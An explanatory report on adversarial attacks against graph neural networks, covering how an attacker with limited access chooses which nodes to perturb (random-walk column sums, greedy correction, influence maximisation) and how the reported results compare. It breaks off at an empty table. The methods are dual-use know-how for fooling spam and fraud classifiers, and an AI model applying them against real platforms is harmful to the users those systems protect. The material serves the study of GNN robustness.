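# Choosing which nodes to attack in graph neural networks, and whether the attacks transfer between architectures

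## What is a graph neural network, and what may an attacker change?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. The GNN represents each node as a list of numbers, which it computes by repeatedly combining the node's data with that of its neighbours. Companies and researchers use GNNs for recommendation, fraud detection, drug discovery and the analysis of social networks. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes some of the GNN's predictions wrong. Because the prediction for each node depends partly on its neighbours, an attacker can make the prediction for one node wrong by changing another. An attacker who can reach only a few nodes therefore has to choose which ones to change.

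A social network can be represented as a graph in which each account is a node, each friendship is an edge, and the profile supplies the node's features, such as the words the account uses. If moderators have labelled some accounts "spammer" or "genuine", predicting the labels of all the others is called node classification. An attacker might run a few bot accounts in this network. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) uses this example to argue that most studies assume the attacker can do too much, because bots are unlikely to be among the best-connected accounts and celebrities' accounts are hard to hack.

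### One layer of a GNN

Let the graph have N nodes. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge links nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row of D numbers for each node. The most common GNN in attack research is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

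$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here H^(l) holds the representations of all nodes after l layers, one row per node, and H^(0) is X. The matrix Ã is A plus a link from every node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own data. The diagonal matrix D̃ holds each node's degree, which is its number of links, including the link to itself. W^(l) contains the weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

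For a single node i, the formula is a weighted sum over i and its neighbours. Node j has the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is the degree, so the more friends an account has, the less each of them counts. After the last layer, a softmax function turns each node's scores into class probabilities, and training adjusts the model's learned weights until it classifies the labelled nodes correctly. Kipf and Welling used only 20 labelled nodes per class on their citation graphs, but they trained on the features and edges of every node, including the test nodes. This setting is called transductive.

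Mixing in the neighbours helps because linked nodes tend to share a label, a property called homophily. For example, friends of spammers are more often spammers. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that the same mixing makes indirect attacks possible, in which an attacker changes a node's prediction without altering its features or its edges.

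### Six ways to combine neighbours

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, describe a GNN layer as two steps. The first aggregates the neighbours' representations and the second combines the result with the node's own. The architectures that recur in attack studies fill in these steps differently:

- GCN takes an average of the node and its neighbours, with weights that depend only on degrees.
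- GAT, the graph attention network of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the features of the two nodes.
- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a fixed number of neighbours at random, aggregates them and attaches the result to the node's own representation.
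- GIN, the graph isomorphism network of Xu and colleagues, adds the neighbours up without averaging and feeds the sum to a small multi-layer network.
- APPNP, from Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, first makes a prediction from each node's own features, then spreads the predictions along the edges in K steps, mixing some of the original prediction back in at each step.
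- JK-Net, the jumping knowledge network, keeps the output of every layer and merges them at the end, by concatenation or by taking the largest value in each position.

These differences affect what an attacker can do with a bot. In a GCN, editing the bot's profile changes the numbers it passes on but not their weight, which depends only on the edges. In a GAT, the edit can change the weight as well. A GIN does not scale down the bot's contribution when the neighbour has many other friends. GraphSAGE samples neighbours, so it may leave the bot out. Hamilton and colleagues sampled 25 neighbours at one depth and 10 at the other.

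### Why a change travels

In a chain of three accounts, a bot is connected to a friend, and the friend is connected to a target. In a simplified GNN, each account has a single number, and each layer replaces it with the plain average of that number and its neighbours' numbers. After one layer, the target's number is the average of its own and the friend's, so the bot has not affected it. But the friend's number is now the average of all three original numbers, so after the second layer the target's number is 5/12 of its own original number plus 5/12 of the friend's and 1/6 of the bot's.

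Suppose all three start at −0.2 and the platform treats negative values as spam. If the bot rewrites its profile so that its value becomes +2, the target ends at about +0.17 and passes as genuine. If the friend has 98 more friends, all at −0.2, the bot's share of the target's final value falls from 1/6 to 1/202, and the target stays at about −0.19. The bot's influence therefore depends on both its distance from the target and the degrees of the nodes along the path, which is why random walks on the graph are useful for choosing which nodes to attack.

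In general, a GNN with L layers lets a change at one node reach every node up to L edges, or hops, away. In APPNP, this limit is K, the number of spreading steps, regardless of the depth of its neural network. Klicpera and colleagues measured average shortest paths of 5.3 to 9.3 hops in four graphs of academic papers and authors, so in a two-layer GCN a change at any one node reaches only a small part of such a graph. A seven-layer JK-Net reaches as far as the average path in three of the four.

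An experiment by Ma and colleagues is consistent with this. They added the same disturbance to the features of 1% of the nodes in Cora, a small citation graph, choosing the nodes at random after excluding the best-connected tenth. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.3% for a two-layer GCN, and from 86.2% to 68.8% for a seven-layer JK-Net with concatenation. The two models differ in both depth and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reach.

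### The choices that define an attack

An evasion attack changes the graph after the victim model (the GNN under attack) has trained and leaves the model as it is, while a poisoning attack changes the graph on which the model trains. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, consider evasion unrealistic for node classification, because in the transductive setting the model has to train again on any graph it labels. This objection is fair for the benchmarks but less so for deployed systems. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE to label unseen nodes, such as new Reddit posts, without retraining, and a platform that works this way exposes a fixed model to a changing graph.

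The attacker also chooses an aim. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack targeted if it tries to make the model wrong about a small set of nodes, and untargeted if it tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) instead calls an attack targeted if it forces one particular wrong label, and non-targeted if any wrong label will do. Work on node classification usually follows the first definition.

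Then there is the question of what the attacker alters:

- Feature edits: the bot rewrites its profile.
- Edge edits: the bot adds or drops friends.
- Node injection: the attacker registers new accounts, with features and friendships of the attacker's choosing.

Papers group these attacks differently. *JANUS* (2025) puts feature and edge edits in one category, because both leave the set of nodes unchanged, and node injection in another. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) divides attacks into those on features and those on structure, each with an evasion and a poisoning form.

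*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues for injection on the grounds that editing existing parts of a graph requires permission. An attacker seldom has that permission for an arbitrary account, but anyone can open a new one. Ma and colleagues address the same problem by limiting edits to nodes that an attacker could plausibly own. Injection still affects existing accounts, because a new friendship changes the neighbourhood of the account at its other end. *JANUS* therefore limits the number of both new nodes and new edges.

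The last choice is how much the attacker knows, which Jin and colleagues divide into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the victim model's parameters and the training labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but can use the training data and labels to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for planning the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels, but can read the graph and the features and query the victim model for its outputs.

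Other papers define these terms differently. Ma and colleagues also call their setting black-box, but they rule out access to queries, predictions and embeddings, which are the representations that a model computes for nodes. *PEANUT* (2026), an injection method, uses "black-box" for a setting in which the attacker has node embeddings. In the 2019 review by Xu and colleagues, a gray-box attacker has full access to the victim model while training a generator of adversarial examples, then works without it. Attackers in two "black-box" studies can therefore have quite different access, so a comparison has to be based on the access each attacker had.

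### Target nodes and perturbed nodes

A target node is one whose prediction the attacker wants to make wrong, and a perturbed node is one whose features or edges the attacker changes. Zügner and colleagues introduced this distinction to the field, under the names "targets" and "attackers". Their example is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to cause a wrong prediction about another account that the fraudster does not control. They call an attack direct if the target is itself the perturbed node, and an influencer attack if the attacker may perturb only other nodes.

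An untargeted attack with bots separates the roles most sharply. All N accounts are targets, and the perturbed nodes are the handful of bots.

The literature uses "node selection" for two different choices. Ma and colleagues use it for the attacker's choice of which nodes to perturb. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, use "target node selection" for the evaluator's choice of which nodes to score an attack on. Only the attacker's choice is part of the attack, but changing either can change the reported success rate. This report uses "node selection" only for the attacker's choice.

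### Three formulations

Most published attacks solve a version of one of three optimisation problems, which differ in what the attacker chooses and in whether the model is retrained after the attack.

#### Choosing a set of nodes

The problem of Ma and colleagues is the purest form of node selection. With V the set of all nodes, the attacker looks for a subset S that solves

$$\max_{S \subseteq V}\; h(S) = \frac{g_1(S) + g_2(S) + \cdots + g_N(S)}{N} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| \le r, \quad d_i \le m \text{ for every } i \in S$$

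The function gᵢ(S) is 1 if the model misclassifies node i when the attacker perturbs the nodes in S, and 0 otherwise, so h(S) is the misclassification rate. The number r limits how many nodes the attacker may perturb, and m limits how many connections each may have, which excludes the best-connected nodes. In the experiments, r is 1% of the nodes, and m is the lowest degree among the best-connected 10% of nodes, or the best-connected 30% in a stricter version.

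The attacker adds the same fixed vector ε to the features of every selected node, so S is the only thing left to optimise. Ma and colleagues did use some information from inside the model to build ε. They averaged the model's gradients over all nodes to find the 2% of features that matter most and the direction in which to push them. They regard this as a substitute for the domain knowledge that a real attacker would have, and they don't use the gradients to select nodes.

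The rate h(S) moves in jumps, as each node is either right or wrong, so Ma and colleagues first write the problem with a smooth loss in its place:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\max_{k} H_{jk} - H_{jy_j}\right)$$

where H_jk is the score that the model gives to class k at node j, and y_j is the true class. A correctly classified node adds zero to this sum, and a misclassified node adds the gap between the winning score and the true one. An attack can therefore raise the loss by making wrong predictions more wrong, with no new errors at all.

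#### Lowering the margin of one target

The second problem has a single target node v₀ and a limited number of edge flips, where a flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. In the notation of Zügner and colleagues, whose attack is known as Nettack, it is

$$\max_{A'}\;\left[\max_{c \ne y}\, \ln Z_{v_0,c} - \ln Z_{v_0,y}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

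A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, and Z_{v₀,c} is the probability the model then assigns to class c for the target. The class y is the target's original one, either its true label or the model's prediction on the clean graph. The expression in square brackets is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so the target is misclassified once it rises above zero. The sum counts each flipped edge once, and Δ is the budget.

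The full version also lets the attacker flip feature entries, which count toward the same budget, and requires every changed edge to include at least one node the attacker controls. In a social network, for example, the attacker can make a bot befriend a user it doesn't control, but can't make two such users befriend each other.

Zügner and colleagues doubt that a budget is enough to keep an attack hidden, so they add two conditions. First, the degrees in the altered graph must pass a statistical test, with a deliberately strict threshold, of whether they follow the same power law as the original degrees. Second, a node may gain a feature only if that feature already occurs together with the node's existing features elsewhere in the graph. For example, a paper on Bayesian inference may gain the word "probability", but not a word from an unrelated field.

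#### Poisoning, with training inside the problem

For a poisoning attack the model's parameters are themselves a result of the attacker's changes. Zügner and Günnemann, in the attack known as Metattack, write the problem in two levels:

$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big)$$

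G is the original graph and Ĝ the poisoned one. Φ(G) is the set of graphs that the rules allow: at most Δ edge changes, no node left without edges, and a nearly unchanged distribution of degrees. f is the GNN with parameters θ. The right-hand part is the victim's training, which finds the parameters θ* that best fit the labelled nodes of the poisoned graph. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim, which is to make the trained model as bad as possible. Every candidate graph has its own θ*, so in principle the attacker must train a new model to evaluate each change.

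The attacker also cannot see the labels of the test nodes, so Zügner and Günnemann try two substitutes for the loss on those nodes. The first is to maximise the training loss, on the reasoning that a model that fails on its training nodes will most likely fail on others too. The second is to train a model on the clean labels, use it to predict the labels of all remaining nodes, and maximise the loss against those predictions.

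Nettack's optimization problem has the same two levels for poisoning. For evasion, the problem has no inner level because θ is fixed at the value learned from the clean graph.

### The size of the search

None of these problems yields to trying every option. Cora has 2,708 nodes, and 1% of them is 27. The number of ways to choose 27 nodes from 2,708 is

$$\binom{2708}{27} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{64}$$

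A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need around 10⁴⁸ years to test them all. The degree limit hardly helps, because about 2 × 10⁶³ sets remain even without the best-connected tenth of the nodes.

There are also too many combinations of edge changes to try them all. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker could flip, so five flips allow more than 10³⁰ combinations. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker also can't search for a good solution by making small changes, as is usual in attacks on image classifiers. Practical attacks therefore score nodes or edges one at a time and pick greedily, relax the zeros and ones that represent absent and present edges to values in between, or train a policy to choose.

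### The standard graphs

Much of the evidence comes from six datasets. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are citation graphs in which nodes are papers, edges are citations, features record the words in each paper, and labels are subject areas. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia articles, and ogbn-arxiv is a much larger citation graph. The figures for the first three datasets come from Kipf and Welling, and those for the other three come from Ngo and colleagues.

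| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Edges per node | Classes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 2.0 | 7 | homophilous |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 1.4 | 6 | homophilous |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 2.2 | 3 | homophilous |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 15.9 | 5 | heterophilous |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 41.7 | 5 | heterophilous |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 6.9 | 40 | large-scale |

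In a heterophilous graph, linked nodes often have different labels, and this seems to change how attacks behave. Ngo and colleagues averaged the results of seven attacks on four undefended GNNs. With one edge flip per target, the misclassification rate was 34.0% on the two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, and 27.8% on the three homophilous ones. With five flips, it was 46.9% on the heterophilous graphs and 52.2% on the homophilous ones. Homophily may not fully explain these differences, because Chameleon and Squirrel also have many times more edges per node than the citation graphs.

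Papers sometimes use the same name for different graphs. Ngo and colleagues list Citeseer with 3,327 nodes and 3,668 edges, but Klicpera and colleagues give that same edge count for its largest connected part, which has only 2,110 nodes. Zügner and colleagues count 3,757 edges in a part that also has 2,110 nodes. Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, is a different graph from Cora. These differences affect the attack budget, since 1% of the nodes is 33 on the whole of Citeseer and 21 on its largest connected part.

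## Which nodes should an attacker choose who sees only the graph?

Every GNN passes information along the edges of its graph, so an attacker who knows the edges and nothing about the model can still estimate which nodes have the most influence. The simplest estimate is a centrality measure, a score for how important a node's position in the network is. Ma and colleagues, in the 2020 study that limits the attacker to 1% of the nodes and excludes the best-connected ones, compared three such measures:

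- Degree is the number of links a node has.
- Betweenness measures how often a node lies between others. For every pair of other nodes, it takes the share of the shortest paths between them that run through the node, and it adds up these shares.
- PageRank is the share of its time that a random walker spends at the node. At each step the walker follows a random link with a probability of 85%, and otherwise jumps to a random node.

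The attacker drops every node above the degree cap and perturbs the highest-scoring nodes that remain. Degree has some theoretical support, since *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* proves that, in a simplified GCN, an attacker who can edit every node should change each one in proportion to the square root of its degree. Degree also takes little compute. Betweenness requires the shortest paths from every node, which took 325 minutes on PubMed in *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021).

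### From the gradient to a random walk

Network scientists devised these measures for other purposes, whereas Ma and colleagues derived a score from the GCN itself. They started with a white-box attacker, who can compute how changes to each node affect the loss, and then removed from that calculation everything that depends on the model.

Suppose the attacker adds the vector ε to the features of node i. To a first approximation, the loss changes by

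$$\Delta_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial H_j}\right)^{T} \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\,\epsilon$$

where H_j holds the class scores of node j and 𝓛_j is that node's term in the loss. The second factor is how far a change at node i moves the scores of node j, and the first is how much that movement raises the loss.

For the second factor, Ma and colleagues use the variant of the GCN in which each node takes the plain average of itself and its neighbours. Let M be the matrix with M_ji = 1/d_j if i is node j or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise, where d_j is the number of j's neighbours plus one. M describes a random walker who, at each step, stays put or moves to one of the current node's neighbours, all with equal probability. The entry [M^L]_ji is the probability that a walker who starts at j is at i after L steps. In the earlier chain of three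 accounts, the bot's share of 1/6 in the target's final number is one of these entries, because the walker goes from the target to the friend with probability 1/2 and then from the friend to the bot with probability 1/3.

If the layers contained no nonlinear functions, the second factor would be exactly [M^L]_ji times W, the product of all the weight matrices. But a GCN usually has a ReLU between its layers, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a zero blocks whatever would have passed along that path. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, the paper that introduced JK-Net, handle this by assuming that every path through the network is open with the same probability ρ. On average, then,

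$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = \rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W$$

For the first factor, Ma and colleagues assume that every node's label follows the same distribution, and that the model confuses any two classes equally often at every node. The expected value of the first factor is then the same vector c for all nodes. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] \approx C \sum_{j=1}^{N} [M^L]_{ji}, \qquad C = \rho\, c^{T} W \epsilon$$

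The constant C contains everything the attacker does not know, and it is the same for every node, so the ranking depends only on the sum of column i of M^L. The attacker can compute this sum, which Ma and colleagues call the random-walk column sum (RWCS), from the edges. Under the first-order approximation, the effects of perturbing several nodes add up, so the attacker chooses the r highest-scoring nodes whose degree is below the cap.

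RWCS is close to PageRank, as one of the paper's reviewers noted. Ma and colleagues use a version of PageRank whose score is, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of the RWCS scores for all walk lengths, where each length gets 85% of the weight of the length one step shorter. The derivation therefore also explains why choosing nodes by PageRank should be a good way to raise a GCN's loss.

### How far to trust the derivation

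The analysis depends mainly on the assumption that all paths are equally likely. This is not literally true, because whether a ReLU lets a number through depends on the node's features and the trained weights. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the work of Ma and colleagues, listed the assumption as a possible limit on the work's use in practice.

The evidence that influence in a GCN follows random-walk probabilities is mostly visual. Xu and colleagues drew heat maps of the influence on single nodes in trained GCNs and of the random-walk probabilities from the same nodes, and found them similar. They also worked out the result for the standard GCN, which weights each neighbour by the degrees of both nodes. Only the factors for the two ends of a path differ, so the result is nearly the same when those two nodes have similar degrees.

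*On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) proves a weaker result without assuming anything about the paths. The influence of one node on another is at most a model-dependent constant times the corresponding entry of a power of the message-passing matrix. This supports using walks to rule nodes out, because a node that few walks reach cannot have much influence. The bound does not show that the highest-scoring nodes have the most influence, since their true influence may be far below it.

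The sign of C also matters. If ε pushed the scores in a harmless direction, C would be negative and the nodes with the highest column sums would be the worst choice. An attacker can use the graph to choose which nodes to change, but needs information from another source to decide how to change them.

### Nine nodes

A small example shows what the column sum misses. Nodes a and b each link to the same four leaves, and a separate node c links to two other leaves. The GNN has one layer (L = 1), and every node also links to itself.

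Each of the first four leaves averages its own number with a's and b's, so node a has an influence of 1/3 on each of these leaves. It has an influence of 1/5 on itself, because it averages over itself and four leaves. Its column sum is 4/3 + 1/5 = 1.53, and b's is the same. Node c has an influence of 1/2 on each of its two leaves and 1/3 on itself, for a column sum of 1.33. An attacker who may perturb two nodes and uses RWCS picks a and b. Degree, betweenness and PageRank lead to the same choice.

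Now suppose that the model misclassifies a node once the perturbed nodes' total influence on it exceeds 0.3.

| Perturbed nodes | Influence on each of the four leaves | Influence on each of c's two leaves | Influence on a, b and c | Total influence | Misclassified nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 3.07 | 4 of 9 |
| a and c | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0, 0.33 | 2.87 | 7 of 9 |

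Node a alone pushes the four leaves past 0.3, so adding b doubles the influence on them without flipping any more nodes. Node c has less influence in total, but all of it falls on nodes that a doesn't reach. Attacking a and b therefore produces more total influence, which is what the first-order estimate of the loss measures, but causes fewer errors than attacking a and c.

### Why the loss rises and the error rate does not

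Ma and colleagues saw the same thing when they attacked a GCN on Citeseer with perturbations of increasing strength. Under RWCS, the loss rose almost linearly, as the first-order approximation predicts, and much faster than under degree or betweenness, but accuracy soon stopped falling. Their corrected method, described below, raised the loss the least and lowered accuracy the most once the perturbation was large. Accuracy also levelled off when they changed more features per node and kept the size of each change fixed.

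The derivation gives a further reason for the gap. In the loss that Ma and colleagues analyse, a correctly classified node's term stays at zero when its scores change slightly, so the gradient comes entirely from nodes the model already misclassifies. Strictly, RWCS is a rule for making existing errors worse, and it causes new ones only to the extent that influence on misclassified nodes goes along with influence on correctly classified ones. The experiments measured cross-entropy, which responds to correctly classified nodes but, like the analysed loss, keeps growing after a node becomes misclassified.

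### The greedy correction

The remedy is to ignore influence on nodes that the attack has probably already flipped. Ma and colleagues justify this using submodular functions, which are functions of a set where each added element contributes less the larger the set already is. If one well-placed perturbed node is enough to flip any target that can be flipped, then each perturbed node covers a fixed group of targets, and the number of errors is the size of the union of these groups. A target in several groups counts only once, so the number of errors is submodular. For such functions, a greedy method that always adds the element with the largest gain comes within a constant factor of the best set.

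Real targets sometimes need several perturbed neighbours before they flip, so Ma and colleagues prove only that the misclassification rate is approximately submodular, and only under a strict condition. For any group of perturbed nodes that causes errors, more than r/(r+1) of the targets it flips must be ones that some member of the group could flip alone. With r = 27 perturbed nodes on Cora, that is more than 96%. Ma and colleagues also assume that perturbing more nodes never corrects an earlier error. The theorem is better read as a reason to use the greedy method than as a guarantee of its performance.

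The resulting method, greedily corrected RWCS (GC-RWCS), works as follows:

1. Compute M^L with L = 4. For each target, mark the 30 nodes with the most influence on it with a 1 and set the rest to 0.
2. Score each candidate by the number of targets for which it has a 1.
3. Select the candidate with the highest score.
4. Delete the targets that this candidate covers, so that they no longer count for anyone.
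5. Remove the selected node's direct neighbours from the candidates, because nearby nodes tend to affect the same targets.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget is spent.

In the nine-node example, a and b each cover five nodes and c covers three. After the attacker selects a, the four leaves it shares with b no longer count, so b's score falls to one and the attacker selects c next.

### Thresholds and influence maximisation

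GC-RWCS contains two rules of thumb: the cut-off at 30 and the removal of neighbours. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replaced them with a derivation that starts from the misclassification rate and not from the loss. They keep the assumption of equally likely paths. The expected scores of a target j then move in a straight line with the total influence of the perturbed nodes, and the model misclassifies j when

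$$\sum_{i \in S} B_{ji} > \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{\bar{H}_{jy_j} - \bar{H}_{jk}}{(W_k - W_{y_j})^{T}\epsilon}$$

B is M^L, S is the set of perturbed nodes, y_j is the true class and k is the wrong class the model predicts after the attack. The numerator is the model's lead for the true class on the clean graph, and the denominator is how fast ε reduces that lead. Each target has its own threshold, which is high if the model was confident or if ε has little effect on the scores of these two classes. The analysis treats the threshold as a constant, but with more than two classes it can vary with S, because k can depend on S.

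This problem has the same form as influence maximisation in social networks, where a planner picks a few people to adopt a product first and others follow once enough of their contacts have adopted it. The attack is simpler because influence passes in a single step from perturbed nodes to targets, but it is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof turns set cover, the problem of deciding whether r of some given sets together contain every item, into an attack. Each set becomes a node the attacker may perturb, each item becomes a target, and the thresholds are low enough for one perturbed node to flip every target it reaches. An attacker who could always find the best r nodes could therefore solve any set cover problem.

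The attacker also doesn't know the thresholds, since they depend on the model's weights. Ma and colleagues solve both difficulties at once by treating the thresholds as random. If F_j(x) is the probability that target j's threshold lies below x, the expected number of errors is

$$h(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j\left(\sum_{i \in S} B_{ji}\right)$$

This function is submodular if every F_j is concave for positive values, meaning that a higher positive threshold is never more likely than a lower one. The thresholds don't have to be independent. If a submodular function never decreases as the set grows, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

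Two choices of distribution give two practical rules. InfMax-Unif assumes that thresholds are spread evenly between some negative number and a positive number u. Apart from constants, it maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min\left(\sum_{i \in S} B_{ji},\; u\right)$$

so influence on a target counts only up to u. If u is infinite, nothing is ever capped and the rule is RWCS. With u = 0.3 in the nine-node example, a is the best first choice. After that, b would add only 0.2, from its influence on itself, while c would add 0.9. InfMax-Norm assumes a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which replaces the sudden cap with a gradual one. In both rules, a negative threshold represents a node that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

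To check the concavity condition, Ma and colleagues trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora from different starting points and plotted the estimated thresholds of 18 randomly chosen nodes. For most of these nodes, higher positive values were rarer, which is reasonable support for the assumed shape of the distribution. However, the two rules also give every node the same distribution, which Ma and colleagues expect to be far from the truth. The 63% guarantee applies to the expected number of errors under the assumed distribution, and a particular victim model may behave differently. Because neighbouring nodes tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, the actual number of errors can vary more around its average than it would if the nodes were independent.

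### What the experiments found

In 2020, Ma and colleagues tested the centrality measures, RWCS and GC-RWCS on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. They split each dataset at random into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test nodes, and repeated every experiment 40 times with a new split each time. The attacker perturbed 1% of the nodes, and the cap excluded the best-connected 10% or 30%. The victim models were a two-layer GCN and two seven-layer JK-Nets, JKNetConcat and JKNetMaxpool. The table gives the accuracy of JKNetConcat in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

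| Selection rule | Cora, 10% cap | Cora, 30% cap | Citeseer, 10% cap | Citeseer, 30% cap | PubMed, 10% cap | PubMed, 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.2 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Random | 68.8 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Degree | 60.7 | 64.9 | 52.5 | 56.9 | 63.4 | 72.4 |
| Betweenness | 60.5 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 74.1 |
| PageRank | 71.6 | 79.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
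| RWCS | 71.2 | 79.3 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 77.8 |
| GC-RWCS | 52.7 | 59.1 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 62.1 | 69.2 |

RWCS, the score with the longest derivation, often does worse than choosing nodes at random. Across three victim models and three datasets, it did worse in eight of nine cases with the 30% cap, and in three of nine with the 10% cap. On Cora with the 30% cap, for example, RWCS left JKNetConcat's accuracy at 79.3%, while randomly chosen nodes lowered it to 70.7%.

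A likely reason, which Ma and colleagues do not test, is that the column sum favours nodes whose neighbours have few other links. With L = 1, a node with three neighbours that have no other links scores 1.75. If each of those neighbours had nine more links, the node would score 0.52. Once the cap has removed the hubs, the top scorers may be the centres of small, nearly isolated clusters, where the perturbation overwhelms a handful of nodes and reaches no others. A random node in a well-connected part of the graph affects many more nodes, but more weakly. This would also explain why RWCS falls furthest behind on the JK-Nets, whose seven layers spread a perturbation far through the graph. On the two-layer GCN, with the same cap, RWCS and random choice differed by no more than 0.5 points.

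The greedy correction makes a large difference. GC-RWCS was significantly better than every other rule in 14 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and cap. Its largest effect was on JKNetConcat on Cora, where it lowered accuracy by 33.5 points, although attacking random nodes also lowered it by 17.4. The advantage is small on the GCN. With the 10% cap, GC-RWCS beat the best centrality measure by 2.4 points on Citeseer and 1.2 on PubMed, and lost to degree by 0.3 on Cora. One of the paper's reviewers remarked that the attack seemed weaker on the GCN. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's depth loses little, since accuracy typically varied by less than 2 points for any L from 3 to 7.

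In 2021, Ma and colleagues kept most of this design but replaced JKNetConcat with a GAT and set both u and σ to 0.01. Both InfMax rules beat all earlier rules in 15 of 18 cases, though their margin over GC-RWCS was modest. With the 10% cap, InfMax-Unif reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 68.8%, compared with 70.0% for GC-RWCS and 73.4% for degree. The largest gain was on PubMed with the 30% cap, where InfMax-Norm reduced the GAT's accuracy to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for GC-RWCS. So most of the improvement over plain RWCS comes from no longer counting the same targets twice, and the exact form of the correction matters less. On a synthetic graph with four communities, the better rules also spread their choices more evenly over the communities.

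### Is the attack really black-box?

All of these rules select nodes from the edges alone, but the full attack also needs the vector ε, which in 2020 came from the victim model's own gradients. A reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper objected that the method is therefore "not truly black-box". To show that domain knowledge can replace the gradients, Ma and colleagues also ran the attack on two synthetic graphs of 3,000 nodes and ten features, where the attacker knew a few important features but nothing about the trained model. GC-RWCS was the best rule in four of six cases on these graphs, and degree was slightly better in the other two.

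Ma and colleagues (2021) concede that the earlier set-up was "not completely black-box", and replace the victim's gradients with those of 20 proxy GCNs, trained independently on different splits of the data. The attacker keeps only features whose gradients have the same direction in at least 16 of the 20 proxies, then changes the 2% with the largest average gradients. The attacker uses the same vector of feature changes against the GCN, the GAT and the JK-Net, so needs to know neither the victim's parameters nor its architecture.

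With proxies, the attacker doesn't need the victim model, but the proxies must still be trained on the features and labels of the same graph. In the three-level scheme of Jin and colleagues, an attacker who trains a surrogate on the labels is gray-box. The proxies also train on different random splits, so their training data will include the labels of some of the victim's test nodes.

The perturbation also grew when the method changed, from adding or subtracting 1 in each selected feature in the 2020 experiments to 10 in the 2021 experiments. Features in Cora and Citeseer record whether a word occurs, so no real paper could have a value of 10. With the stronger perturbation, GC-RWCS lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 70.0%, compared with 78.3% in a rerun of the old set-up. Because both the method and the perturbation size changed, the two results cannot show how much an attacker loses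 by using proxies.

### A conflicting rerun

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposes its own surrogate-based attack, independently retested all of these rules and got much less favourable results. It used 20 trials per setting, 1% of the nodes and the 10% cap, and also built ε from 20 proxy GCNs. Its results broadly agree with the earlier ones on Citeseer, where GC-RWCS and the InfMax rules match or beat degree, but do not agree at all on PubMed. The table compares accuracies (%) from the 2021 paper and the 2024 rerun.

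| Selection rule on PubMed | GCN, 2021 | GCN, 2024 | GAT, 2021 | GAT, 2024 |
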